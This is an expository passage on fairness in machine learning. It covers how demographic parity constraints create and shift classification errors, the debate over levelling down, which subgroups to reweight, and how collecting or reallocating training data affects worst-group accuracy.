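A fairness constraint can also create errors where there were none. In the cut-off example, 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority are truly positive, and a classifier that knows each person's group makes no errors. Now require demographic parity, so that both groups have the same rate $r$ of positive predictions. The number of errors is at least

$$80\,(0.6-r)+20\,(r-0.4)=40-60r,$$

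for $r$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The best choice is $r=0.6$, the majority's true rate. The classifier then makes 4 errors, all in the minority, exactly as ERM did with a single cut-off.

Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove that this holds more generally. If one group has more than half the data and the features and group determine the label, the most accurate classifier with exact parity gives every group the majority's label distribution. If the constraint allows a total violation of $\epsilon$ and the majority's share is $\tfrac12+\delta$, every group's distribution stays within $(\tfrac12+\tfrac1{4\delta})\epsilon$ of the majority's in total variation. This bound is $1.33\epsilon$ for an 80% majority but $5.5\epsilon$ for a 55% majority, so it is loose when the groups are close in size. Weaker versions hold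 for penalties based on mutual information and similar measures. The result does not apply to constraints that compare groups only among people with the same true label.

Their remedy, SA-DRO, adds worst-case reweighting to the parity penalty. An adversary changes the groups' shares within a chosen distance of the original ones, and the classifier minimises its worst-case loss plus the penalty. In the example, with a strong penalty and a χ² radius above 0.56, the adversary can give the minority more than half the weight. The common rate then moves to 0.5, which produces an error rate of 10% in each group and 10 errors in total. Lei and colleagues report that SA-DRO reduced the bias towards the majority in their experiments. But it moves the errors caused by parity from one group to another and can increase their total number. Where the groups' true rates differ, as they do here, dropping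 the parity requirement would remove these errors.

### The dispute over levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to equalising groups by making the better-served one worse off, which they call levelling down. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. A developer can first reclassify Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, which misses more cancers without helping any Black patients.

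Many fairness methods improve results for one group and worsen them for the other, because requiring equality does not set the level at which the groups should be equal. Designers choose the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint, and changing uncertain predictions in both groups loses less accuracy than making all the changes in one. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in the standard examples from both fairness toolkits they tested. With reweighting on the German credit data, for instance, women's results improved and men's got worse. The researchers propose minimum rates instead, such as a required share of cancers found in every group.

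This objection does not apply to every error shift. In the shared cut-off example, no classifier with one cut-off could have removed the minority's two errors without adding the majority's eight. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, however, every model had the group indicator as an input, so a designer could have raised predicted risks in one group without lowering them in the other. The extra missed cases in the higher-prevalence group were therefore largely levelling down.

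A fall in measured performance can also be justified if the labels are unjust. Ionescu and colleagues note that past loan approvals partly reflect discrimination, so a model that departs from them may be fairer even if it looks less accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down might be defensible as a means of social change, but argue that developers rarely do the measurement and analysis needed to defend it. Their argument is hard to rebut in cancer screening, where a missed case harms the patient whatever happens to other groups.

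### Which groups to reweight

The group with the worse results may be the wrong one to reweight. Researchers found that a chest X-ray classifier did better for one sex than the other, but balancing the data by sex did not help because the classifier was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which were more common in one sex.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, reproduced this situation in four image and text datasets. A misleading attribute, such as a pacemaker, matched the label for 95% of examples in one group and 80% in the other. In the test data, the attribute was unrelated to the label. The table gives results for each group, averaged over the datasets and the two methods, Group DRO and balanced resampling.

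| Groups used for reweighting | Accuracy in the worse-served group (%) | Gap between the two groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| The two groups themselves | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Group and label | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| Misleading attribute and label | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| All three | 79.2 | 2.0 |

Reweighting the two groups cannot change how often the attribute agrees with the label within each group, so the classifier keeps the shortcut. Reweighting by attribute and label removes it. To explain the differences between schemes, Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each one could bring the training mix to the balanced test mix. The KL divergence was 0.527 for ERM and for any weighting of the two groups, 0.113 for reweighting by attribute and label, and 0 for reweighting by group, attribute and label together. These figures are for the balanced mix relative to the reweighted one,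 the reverse of the paper's printed formula. Lower divergence went with better results in all four datasets.

The researchers built the bias in themselves, so they knew its cause, and they tested only this kind of bias. In practice, the cause may be an attribute that nobody recorded. Reweighting by random groups generally gave worse results than ERM, which is a reason not to reweight by whatever labels happen to be available.

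### Collecting more data

Collecting new data can fix problems that reweighting cannot, depending on the kind of data. With a shared cut-off, adding 60 people to the minority of 20 only gives the two groups equal influence, as weighting would. Recording the feature that separates the groups removes the conflict between them. If one classifier would work well for both groups but one group has too few examples to estimate it, collecting more examples helps but reweighting does not. Having 100 examples instead of 10, for instance, cuts the standard error of an average by a factor of about three.

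Collecting equal numbers from every group may be unnecessary. If a dataset has as many waterbirds as landbirds, and 80% of each appear against water, the four groups make up 40%, 10%, 40% and 10% of the data. The background still doesn't help predict the species, so a classifier gains nothing by using it. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies such mixes in a model where each feature follows a bell curve. Of 117,649 mixes of four groups, a tenth reached an average group accuracy of at least 91.8%, compared with 92.1% for the balanced mix. The model assumes enough data to find the best classifier for each mix, so it leaves out the sampling error that makes very small groups risky.

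Pan and colleagues also derive the change in the mix of training examples that raises accuracy fastest, which can differ from a step towards balance. The formula requires an estimate of how easily a network separates the classes and the misleading attribute. On two sets of composite photographs, as well as CelebA and online comments, adding and removing examples according to the formula raised accuracy faster than moving towards balance. They chose the three starting mixes because the theory predicted a large difference between the two approaches, so the typical advantage is probably smaller.

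In one of these cases, they also used the formula to choose the target for resampling. Repeating examples to reach that target gave a worst-group accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 36.6% when examples were repeated until the groups were equal. The comparison for discarding examples is unreliable because the published average accuracy for equal groups (77.7%) is lower than the worst-group accuracy (83.7%), which is impossible. For last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and CelebA, replacing the balanced set with an unequal one of the same size maintained or improved worst-group accuracy in the four methods they tried. This matters most where minority examples are hard to find.
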